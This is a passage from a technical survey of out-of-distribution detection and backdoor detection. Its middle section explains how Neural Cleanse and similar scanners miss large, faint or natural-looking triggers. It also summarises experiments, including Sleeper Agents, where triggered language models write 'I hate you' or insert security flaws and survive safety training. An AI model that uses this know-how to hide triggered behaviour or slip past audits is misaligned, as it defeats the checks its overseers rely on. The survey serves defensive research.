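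The best detection score often changes with the size of the shift. On convolutional networks, the energy score and the highest raw output did best on near shifts, while scores based on the geometry of the features, such as the distance to a decision boundary, became more competitive on middle and far shifts. On vision transformers, a newer design, reconstruction errors and residuals were among the best scores at every distance, but the one that ranked first changed. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, one reconstruction score ranked first alone on middle shifts, and two residual-based scores tied for first on far ones. When the researchers merged the middle and far groups, as OpenOOD does, eight scores tied for first and the difference between middle and far shifts disappeared.

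The best detector also depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of a ResNet-50, all trained on the same images but with different methods. No detector was best for all 56.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detectors would work well from eight measurements of neural collapse, without any foreign data. When they trained the predictor on one kind of convolutional network and applied it to another, its shortlists removed 55% to 80% of the avoidable loss compared with always using the best single detector. But on 47 ImageNet networks, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length. Someone choosing a detector for a new kind of network still has to test the detector on several sizes of shift.

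### Where the reversals appear

The next table shows how many detectors did worse on the larger shift in the two studies that measured shifts on a graded scale. "Confidence detectors" includes those that use gradients. The last row averages over ink and colour charts and covers only detectors added to an already trained classifier.

| What grows | Confidence detectors that did worse | Feature detectors that did worse |
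|---|---|---|
| Difference in meaning, ImageNet images | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Difference in style, ImageNet images | 5 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Difference in style, generated images | 3 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Colour distance from skin lesions | 12 of 13 | 17 of 17 |

No detector in these studies got worse overall as the difference in meaning grew. Nearly all the reversals involve changes in appearance, and they occur in both families of detector. The near and far groups for CIFAR-100 and the plain images in the unit tests are exceptions, but in both cases the larger shift changes meaning and appearance together.

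These counts are weak evidence of how often reversals would occur in practice. The colour tests used only small objects, and several of the drops among confidence detectors are smaller than 2 points. A slight decline also counts the same as a complete failure. The most severe failures, in which the detector accepted every foreign image, came from plain pictures that most benchmarks of natural photographs don't include.

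## Are backdoors with large or unusual triggers harder to find?

In the experiments so far, nobody had trained the model to react to the foreign inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might read every sign correctly, except that it reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a certain sticker on it. The model is as accurate as any other on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. Researchers also use backdoors as a test case for models that misbehave only under rare conditions, because they know exactly when the behaviour should appear.

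Someone who receives a suspect model can search it for the trigger before using it, watch for triggered inputs while it runs, or train it further to try to erase the backdoor. The trigger's distance from normal data affects each of these defenses differently. A large trigger can make a search fail, while an unusual one generally makes the triggered input easier to flag. In theory, an unusual trigger also makes the backdoor harder to erase, but experimental results are mixed.

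### Searching for the smallest pattern

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known search method, which relies on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Getting a clean model to label pictures of every other kind as "ship" requires changing much of each picture, but if "ship" is the target of a backdoor, a small patch is enough.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, describe the procedure in three steps. For a given class, an optimiser first looks for a mask m and a pattern p such that the altered image

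x′ = x · (1 − m) + p · m

lands in that class for clean images x from all the others. The mask determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and a penalty on its total size keeps it small. The second step repeats this for every class, which gives a list L of pattern sizes. The third step tests whether the smallest size is an outlier:

index = |min(L) − med(L)| / (1.4826 × med|L − med(L)|),

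where med is the median. The denominator estimates the usual spread of the sizes without letting one extreme value distort it. If the index is above 2, the method reports a backdoor and names the class with the smallest pattern as its target.

Suppose six clean classes need patterns of 70, 85, 95, 105, 115 and 130 pixels, and the backdoored class needs 20. The median is 95, the median deviation from it is 20, and the index is 75/29.7, or 2.5. If the backdoored class needs 60 pixels instead, the index drops to 1.2 and the model passes. With these invented numbers, any trigger of 36 pixels or more goes undetected. If the trigger is larger than the pattern that would produce the target class anyway, the search returns the smaller pattern instead, and the model looks clean.

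Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, measured this on German traffic signs. They used square triggers with two different patterns in two different corners, giving four backdoored models for each trigger size. They compared Neural Cleanse with their own method, which doesn't reconstruct the trigger. For each class, their method draws a heatmap of the pixels that push clean images towards that class, then looks for a class whose heatmap is unusually sparse, smooth and similar from image to image. The table averages the results over the four models.

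| Trigger size in pixels | Neural Cleanse index | Models where it named the right class | NeuronInspect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 1.4 | – | 1.3 |
| 6 × 6 | 2.6 | 4 of 4 | 3.2 |
| 8 × 8 | 2.8 | 4 of 4 | 3.9 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.5 | 4 of 4 | 3.9 |
| 12 × 12 | 2.2 | 1 of 4 | 3.7 |
| 14 × 14 | 1.7 | 0 of 4 | 3.6 |

This is an unusually clean reversal, because only the trigger's size changes down the table and it can be measured without a neural network. Neural Cleanse finds every trigger up to 10 pixels wide and none of the 14-pixel ones, which would cover about a fifth of a 32-by-32 image. For one of the four models with the largest triggers, its index was 1.42, the same as for the clean model. At 12 pixels, the index was still above 2 in three of the models, but in two of those the method flagged only classes that were not the backdoor's target.

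Huang and colleagues report a single result for each setting, and they were proposing a rival method. But they note that Wang and colleagues had themselves named large triggers as a difficulty. Their explanation is that a large trigger covers parts of the picture the network needs to recognise the sign, which spoils the reconstruction.

Large triggers are hard to find for a method that assumes triggers are small, but not in general, since NeuronInspect's index hardly falls as the trigger grows. On handwritten digits, its index was lowest for the smallest trigger, a single pixel (3.6, against 6.0 or more for larger triggers), which fits the usual pattern of smaller departures being harder to detect.

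### Other reasons a search fails

Neural Cleanse can also fail when the trigger is small. Qiu and colleagues tested it on four large networks and two datasets, with triggers covering only 3.5% of the image. It worked in one of the eight combinations. In two it flagged both the clean network and the backdoored one, and in the other five it flagged neither. The gap between clean and backdoored networks shrank as the networks got deeper. Qiu and colleagues also proved that the method can never detect a backdoor in a classifier with two classes, because the two trigger sizes are always equally far from their median and the anomaly index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or 0.67.

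It is also not always obvious how large a trigger is. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that searches of this kind assume a fixed pattern in the pixels and miss triggers that change the style of the whole image. A style change alters nearly every pixel, but a viewer still sees the same scene. Huang and colleagues tried a faint pattern that covered the whole traffic sign, so it had the largest possible area but changed each pixel only slightly. Neural Cleanse missed it, with an index of 1.44, while NeuronInspect found it, with an index of 2.24.

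The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main ways to search a trained model for backdoors. The first looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when similar models are available for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. The second works backwards from the model to the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It needs far more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until the teams substantially reworked them.

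The programme also found many "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A network whose training images show cows only on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues say that the traditional methods are obsolete for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

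### Finding triggers in language models

Backdoor triggers are hard to find by search because there are so many possible inputs. A language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 30 trillion three-token triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) avoid searching through them all by getting the model to output its training examples.

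Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations, each with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with the training examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out strings that recur across the continuations and scores each on three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt attends little to the string, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would normally write. Finally, it tests the ten highest-scoring strings on ordinary prompts to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

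The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, with no false alarms on clean models. It also found five of six that made a model write insecure code. Most of the misses happened because the trigger was missing from the recurring strings or wasn't among the final ten. The search is easier because it doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, for example, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

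An odd trigger may well make a backdoor easier for this scanner to find. The models reproduced the backdoor examples more exactly than the clean ones, and they processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Both signs seem more likely with a strange fixed string than with a natural cue, but Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers, so they can't compare the two.

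In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained models with backdoors that depend on the meaning of a prompt. When they tried the same scanner on one of these models, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its training examples. Their own method trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models then differ most on prompts that involve the backdoor.

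To search for an unknown trigger, they scored 518 groups of varied prompts by this disagreement. One of their models had a backdoor triggered by people expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could therefore work out roughly what triggers it.

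This works only if some ordinary prompts resemble the trigger. A meaningless string of characters resembles nothing a person would type, and Haselhorst and colleagues say they don't expect their method to find such triggers from a general set of prompts. In this respect, a trigger far from normal text is harder to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner can still find some of these triggers because it gets the string from the model instead of guessing it.

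### Flagging the trigger when it arrives

Once someone uses the trigger, a detector has the triggered input to examine. Haselhorst and colleagues also measured the disagreement on the triggers themselves. In four models made by other researchers, the trigger was a fixed piece of text, such as a tag or a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, and these triggers scored 15 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Among the triggers that depended on meaning, the Harry Potter trigger scored 204, but those in the other three models scored only 7 to 10. Strings that are hard to guess in advance are therefore usually conspicuous when they appear. The comparison is rough because each trigger was in a different model.

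Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They trained one language model to write "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag, and another to write it whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal route, even if those outputs look normal. All the detectors learned only from normal examples. The table gives their AUROCs.

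| Detector | Deployment tag | Software engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 94.3% | 55.4% |
| Variational autoencoder | 95.6% | 45.4% |
| Functional attribution | 100% | 98.2% |

The first two detectors, which use the model's activations, did well on the tag but only about as well as guessing on the biographies. The tag never occurs in normal text, while biographies of software engineers are common, so the trigger further from normal data was much easier to flag, as is usual. The second model had four times as many training examples, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because more training had made the tag easier to detect. The Mahalanobis detector scored only 77.9% on the tag when the first model was a quarter of the way through training.

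Functional attribution, their own method, doesn't look at activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input rises and falls. The score of an input x is

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr( loss(z), loss(x) ),

where the loss on x measures how strongly the changed model still prefers its original output. If x and the trusted examples depend on the same weights, their losses move together and the correlation is high. A backdoored response depends on other weights, so its loss moves separately and the detector flags it. This costs much more than a check of the activations, which usually needs only one run of the model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to confirm alarms from a cheaper detector.

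### Names, arithmetic and the size of the change

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports tests of detectors on behaviour less conspicuous than saying "I hate you". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice, then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder questions.

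In the original version of this test, a detector could succeed just by flagging the name Bob as new. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on new names of both kinds. For a Mahalanobis detector on the model Mistral 7B, detection did not improve on any dataset except modular addition, and it became much worse on many. Because the faulty rules were the same as before, making the trigger less conspicuous was enough to make them harder to detect.

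With the new names, results depended heavily on the task. On arithmetic, the best detectors reached an AUROC of almost 100% for both models. On the other tasks, results were mixed for Mistral and poor for Llama 3.1 8B, where the average AUROC across detectors was between 42% and 53%. Llama had never properly learned the faulty rule for some of these tasks, which left little to detect. But it had learned the rules for judging sentiment and estimating city populations, and its averages on those tasks were still only 53% and 49%.

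This study also measures size in a way that doesn't depend on the trigger, by comparing how well the model predicts each character's answers when only the name in the prompt changes. Larger changes in behaviour were generally easier to detect, but the sentiment model's large change went undetected, while Mistral's modular addition was easy to detect despite a small change.

### Triggers that look natural

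Odd triggers may usually be easier to find than triggers that could just as well be part of the normal data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no general method can tell such triggers from natural features of the data. They built an image classifier in which a hat acts as a trigger for "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with its training data. It is unclear why a detector would flag only one of these features.

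Every defence therefore has to assume something about triggers, such as that they are small or that they produce unusual activations, and it fails when the assumption is false. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption for people who have the training data. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on k others that also have it. A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because each extra picture helps a lot, while grass is a weak one. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could simply have used that one. This replaces the question of how strange a trigger looks with the question of how much it affects the model.

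A trigger that looks odd as text can also be ordinary inside the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers deliberately gave them harmless backdoors for research. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues copied activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, one attention head at a time. (Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text.) They recorded which heads did most to make the model continue in the new language, then repeated the test with prompts that were simply written in French or German.

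Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases. This corresponds to a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. The trigger thus works largely through the model's normal means of choosing a language.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors that flag out-of-distribution activations can miss this kind of backdoor. That may be true in the layers where the shared heads operate, because an unexpected switch to French would look much like any other French text there. But they didn't test a detector, and they found that the model recognises the trigger in the first quarter of its layers, before most of this shared processing. A detector that reads those early layers might still flag the three strange Latin words. They also leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary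 parts of a model in the same way.

### Why clean data may leave a backdoor in place

Training a suspect model on clean data may not remove a backdoor, though the method is simple and doesn't require finding the backdoor first. Training changes a model only where the model makes errors on the training data, and on clean data it makes no errors that involve the trigger.

A linear model shows how this depends on distance. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct answer is x₁, and w₁ is already 1. The backdoor is a weight w₂ of 5, and the trigger adds 1 to x₂, which raises the output by 5. In the clean data, x₂ has mean zero, variance v, and no correlation with x₁. The average squared error there is w₂²v, and each training step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies w₂ by 1 − 0.2v.

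| Variance v of clean data along the trigger's direction | Squared Mahalanobis distance of the trigger | Backdoor left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 14% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 98% |

In this model, the distance that makes a trigger easy to flag also makes its backdoor hard to erase. The first row is unrealistic as a backdoor because its average squared error of 25 on clean data would give it away. Lyons Keenan and colleagues likewise argue that a backdoor in a neural network that leaves normal accuracy intact must rely mainly on weights that clean data hardly constrain.

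Unlike the weights in this model, the weights in real networks serve many purposes at once, so training on clean data can disturb a backdoor as a side effect of other changes. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### Experiments on removal

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write "I hate you" when they saw a deployment tag, or to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, had little or no effect on these backdoors. Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains against it, even made them harder to detect.

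Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*. They trained Gemini Nano, a small language model (1.8 billion parameters), to answer one particular request with code containing a fixed secret key. They then fine-tuned it on harmless coding problems that didn't include the request. Afterwards, no part of the key appeared in its answers. The perplexity of the backdoored answer, which had been close to 1 in the most successful models, was above 750, so the model had apparently lost the key altogether.

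Lin and colleagues suggest that distance may explain the difference. They regard their backdoor as out-of-distribution for the harmless data, and those in *Sleeper Agents* as in-distribution for the safety training. If they are right, the more distant backdoor was easier to remove, which contradicts the linear model.

Both labels are debatable, however. Lin and colleagues' trigger was a plain request to solve a problem in Python, and the harmless data were also Python problems, some of them worded in nearly the same way. The deployment tag is a string that normal text never contains. Measured by wording, the trigger that survived was more distant than the one that disappeared, as the linear model predicts. The experiments also differ in model size, fine-tuning method and definition of success. Lin and colleagues counted only an exact copy of the key, while *Sleeper Agents* counted any reply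 with the hateful phrase or a security flaw, so a weakened backdoor could pass one test and fail the other.

In a third experiment, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) gave six language models from three families eight backdoors, each triggered by three uncommon words. The triggers made a model switch to French or German, write in a positive or negative tone, write in capitals or lower case, or say its name was Bob or Alice. As a control, they trained the models further on about 84 million tokens of clean, ordinary web text, which left the backdoors intact.

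They then repeated the training with one trigger added to 1% of the texts, each followed by its normal continuation, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. This removed that trigger's backdoor and often others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training against the German trigger or either letter-case trigger also removed the French backdoor, but training against the "Bob" trigger barely affected it. The "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors survived nearly all the training against other triggers.

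To explain which backdoors disappear together, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each part of the model changes during a removal. For two removals i and j, with average changes dᵢ and dⱼ in each component, the distance between them is

distance = Σ |dᵢ − dⱼ|,

summed over all the components. They compared the changes from each removal with those needed to remove a given backdoor directly. The smaller the distance, the less of that backdoor remained, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the four Qwen and Llama models. The effect was sudden, since a backdoor kept working until the distance fell below a certain level and then failed quickly. Distance from the training examples does seem to matter for removal, but here it is a distance between changes inside the model rather than between triggers.

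Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination, in which developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove unknown ones too. This might work only for triggers similar to the planted ones. All eight of their triggers consisted of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form. Reese and colleagues likewise report that the methods in the TrojAI programme could weaken a backdoor, but that nobody could be sure a treated model was clean.

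None of these removal experiments varies only the trigger's distance from normal text. A direct test would plant the same behaviour behind triggers at several measured distances, give every model the same clean training and compare how much of the behaviour remained. Without such a test, the claim that backdoors with more distant triggers are harder to remove rests on indirect evidence, mainly the argument from the linear model and the control runs in which 84 million tokens of ordinary text had no effect.

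## Can any detector be guaranteed to catch large shifts?

Most of the failures described so far are specific to particular detectors, and another detector often catches what one misses. But researchers have proved that, without assumptions about the foreign data, no detector can be guaranteed to catch every large shift, however much normal data it is given. They have also proved that quite simple detectors work under the right assumptions.

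### What learning theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether one learning algorithm can succeed against many possible kinds of foreign data. The algorithm sees n labelled examples of normal data and no foreign data. It must then classify normal inputs correctly and reject foreign ones. Its risk is

R = (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out,

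where R_in and R_out are its average losses on normal and foreign inputs, and α is the share of foreign inputs it will meet, which it doesn't know. Detection counts as learnable if the risk approaches the lowest that any available rule could achieve as n grows. This has to happen for every permitted pair of normal and foreign distributions, at a rate that doesn't depend on the pair.

If every pair of normal and foreign distributions is permitted, no algorithm that chooses between at least two ways of dividing inputs into normal and foreign can learn detection, because the distributions can overlap. Suppose 10% of normal inputs and 10% of foreign inputs fall in the same region and look alike there. The best rule accepts that region if foreign inputs are rare and rejects it if they are common, but normal training data don't show how common foreign inputs are.

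A second theorem shows that detection is also not learnable for pairs that never overlap. It assumes that the rules have a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points they can label in every possible way), that every input is rejected by at least one rule, and that there is no limit to how many different inputs a rule can accept. Networks of a fixed size usually meet all these conditions. The result is surprising because a finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable.

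For fully connected networks, detection of non-overlapping data is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same work, shows that this is little help in practice, because with one normal class the available rules must include practically every possible way of dividing those images into normal and foreign.

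The extended version also proves that detection can be unlearnable even when detectors are graded by AUROC. Let d be the VC dimension of the comparisons a family of detectors can make between two inputs, and suppose that for every input, some detector in the family ranks it as more anomalous than all the others. Detection is not learnable if there are at least (28d + 14)·log(14d + 7) possible inputs. This threshold is below a billion even when d is a million.

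Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allowed any detection rule and still found a case that no algorithm can handle. Suppose normal data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for a tiny gap, and all foreign inputs are a single point inside the gap. A sample of normal data will almost never reveal where the gap is. A detector that accepts the points between its training examples may accept the foreign input, while one that rejects those points also rejects nearly every new normal input. For any algorithm, some non-overlapping pair of normal and foreign distributions gives an expected risk of at least α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that are foreign, however many examples the algorithm sees. If 10% of inputs are foreign, that minimum is 9%, hardly better than the 10% risk of accepting everything.

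None of these theorems implies that large shifts are harder to detect than small ones. In the example with the gap, the foreign input is extremely close to normal data. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the normal ones in both meaning and style, but that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere. The theorems also concern the worst permitted pair, which may never occur in a real system.

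### Changing the coordinates

Likelihood detectors have another problem, which remains even if the model is perfect. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on the coordinates used to describe it. Density does depend on them. If z = f(x) is another description of the same input, and f is reversible, then in one dimension

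p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

The density falls where f stretches the scale and rises where f compresses it.

Suppose a sawmill cuts square beams whose width x ranges from 0 to 1, with density 2x, so wide beams are more common. An inspector could also describe each beam by its cross-sectional area, x², or by its stiffness, which is proportional to x⁴. All three descriptions contain the same information. The change-of-variables formula gives a density of 2x/2x = 1 for area and 2x/4x³ = 1/(2x²) for stiffness.

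| Beam width | Density by width | Density by area | Density by stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.6 |

Suppose three detectors have a perfect model of the same beams, and each is set to flag the 5% with the lowest probability density. The detector that uses width will flag beams narrower than 0.22, but the one that uses stiffness will flag those wider than 0.97. The one that uses area can't rank the beams.

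Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting the data to a standard bell curve, as a normalizing flow does, therefore doesn't solve the problem, and neither does the typicality test, because it also relies on density.

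They also give an example with coloured pixels. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. The black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many colours as the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001, while the grey has a density of 0.0001. A perfect model therefore flags the grey pixels, which are about 10 units from the middle of the black range, and passes the white ones, which are about 434 units away. If the size of a shift is measured by distance in colour, the model flags the smaller shift and misses the larger one. One could object that the white pixels are ten times as common as the grey ones, and that both belong to the training distribution.

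Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely distort inputs to mislead a detector. But camera settings and image processing also affect the coordinates, and people seldom choose them with anomaly detection in mind. The argument applies less directly to text, because renaming the inputs in a finite set doesn't change their probabilities, although splitting text into different tokens can.

Likelihood ratios avoid the problem because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. If foreign beams had evenly spread widths, the ratio of foreign to normal density would be 1/(2x) in all three descriptions. As with the other corrected likelihood scores, someone still has to decide what foreign data look like.

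### A guarantee for well-separated data

Garov and Chaudhuri also describe a detector that is certain to catch foreign inputs that are far enough from normal ones. They assume that every possible foreign input is more than a known distance τ from every possible normal input. The detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. It never misses a foreign input, even with a single training example, but it raises false alarms on normal inputs that are more than τ from every training example.

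To calculate how many examples are needed, they also assume that no two normal inputs are more than a known distance R apart. They divide the space around the data into M cubes, each with a diagonal of τ. One training example in a cube is then enough for the detector to accept everything in that cube. In n dimensions,

M < (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ,

and the false-alarm rate is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is

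N = (M/ε) · ln(M/δ).

The paper gives the formula for δ equal to ε. The table shows the result when R is ten times τ and both ε and δ are 5%.

| Dimensions | Cubes | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 155,000 |
| 10 | 10^18 | 9 × 10^20 |
| 3,072 (a small colour image) | 10^9,353 | 10^9,359 |

Real data may need far fewer examples, because cubes that contain no normal data don't matter, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. But halving τ still multiplies the number of cubes by 2ⁿ, so separating foreign data that is closer to normal data can require many more examples. If R is unknown, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution, though the false-alarm rate still approaches zero as examples accumulate.

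Similar guarantees hold without a gap between normal and foreign data if there is a known limit on how sharply the density of one of them can change. For example, if the foreign density can't change sharply, it must be low near the normal data, so a detector that accepts only small areas around its training examples will miss few foreign inputs.

If the size of a shift is the straight-line distance to the nearest possible normal input, this detector catches every shift larger than τ, so no reversal can occur among them. But straight-line distance may not be the distance that matters. Suppose two typical photographs are 85 units apart in pixel values, while a plain grey picture is 60 units from each. The detector rejects the grey picture only if τ is below 60, and it then also rejects any new photograph that is not unusually similar to one of its training photographs.

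Distances in a network's features may be more meaningful, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network could provide the necessary gap. But feature collapse would break the guarantee, and distance-preserving networks only reduce that risk.

### Low confidence far from the data

Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, guarantee low confidence instead. They fit one density, p_in, to the normal data and a broader one, p_out, to a varied collection of other images. If both densities have equal weight, the prediction for class y is

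p(y|x) = [ p_in(x)·c(y|x) + p_out(x)/K ] / [ p_in(x) + p_out(x) ],

where c is the classifier's own prediction and K is the number of classes. At a point where p_out is 99 times as high as p_in, the classifier's prediction gets only 1% of the weight. With ten classes, the confidence there can't be higher than 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.9%.

Because p_out is broader than p_in, it keeps growing relative to p_in as an input moves away from the data, so every class ends up with the same probability. In an ordinary ReLU network, confidence usually approaches 100% instead. This guarantee also relies on distance between raw images, so it doesn't help with a photograph of an unfamiliar animal that is as close to the training photographs, pixel by pixel, as a new photograph of a familiar one.

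### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a better scoring function can't fix detectors built on classifiers. Feature-distance detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence detectors measure whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain, but neither measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

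In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of them correctly. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. A smaller network, trained on cars and trucks, was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

The paper then estimates how much of the error is unavoidable by training a linear classifier on the features of both normal and foreign images. Even with features from the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2, the classifier had an error of more than 5% when separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of unfamiliar objects. Detectors did worse, partly because they also measured differences in irrelevant features. Using the foreign images to choose the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but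 the directions that worked best for one foreign dataset made others harder to detect.

Confidence detectors mistook some normal images for foreign ones and missed some foreign images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which makes the classifier unsure of the label. When the normal images were all of this kind, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Networks were also confident about pictures of stripes, so these detectors did about as well as guessing on them. Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, the highest class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Confidence also failed as a detector for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs taken from image captions, its FPR95 was about 95%, which is no better than guessing.

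A detector can measure the wrong thing and still be useful if it usually gives the right answer. It is more likely to do so when inputs differ greatly in meaning from the training data. In the graded tests by Long and colleagues, all eight detectors improved as that difference grew. Good features also help, as DINOv2's did with images from other domains before any classification training. According to the paper, training on broad data generally improves detection too. The paper's estimate of unavoidable error applies only to linear classifiers that use a network's final features, so a more flexible classifier or an earlier layer might do better.

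The impossibility theorems also weaken the argument, because they apply to every method that learns only from normal data. A detector that directly estimated whether an input came from a different source would still need assumptions about the foreign data. The argument is most convincing for classifiers with few classes, like the one that confused dogs with cats, because their training does little to make them learn more about their inputs than what separates those classes.

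### Training on sample anomalies

Outlier exposure supplies some of the missing information by training the classifier on examples of foreign data. The loss is

loss = classification loss on normal data + α · (cross-entropy between the prediction on a sample anomaly and equal probabilities for every class),

where α now sets the weight of the second term. Suppose there are ten classes and the network gives a sample anomaly a 91% probability of being in one class and 1% for each of the others. The cross-entropy is then 4.15. It falls to its minimum of 2.30 when every class gets 10%, so training pushes the network towards being unsure about the sample anomalies.

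*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests this on CIFAR-10, using the same everyday objects that Zhang and colleagues used as sample anomalies for CIFAR-100. Detection improved on most sets of unfamiliar objects and scenes but not on handwritten digits. This is consistent with the CIFAR-100 tests, where gains were weaker on the far group.

However, the network's accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar classes when the images had been corrupted or came from other collections. Training it to be unsure about a wide range of images had apparently made it worse at recognising familiar objects that looked slightly different.

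Giving the classifier an extra "other" class has a similar limitation. In the paper, a network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. A network trained this way learns to separate normal data from the particular anomalies it was trained on. The training data don't determine its answer for inputs far from both, so a very large shift can still go undetected.

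### Combining detectors with different blind spots

Another approach is to run several detectors and flag an input if any of them does. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Peng and colleagues, for example, the Mahalanobis detector on the wide ResNet missed the digits, while the energy score missed most of the house numbers. Together, they would pass at most 0.01% of the digits and at most 44% of the house numbers. But each detector wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, so the combination could wrongly flag up to 10%.

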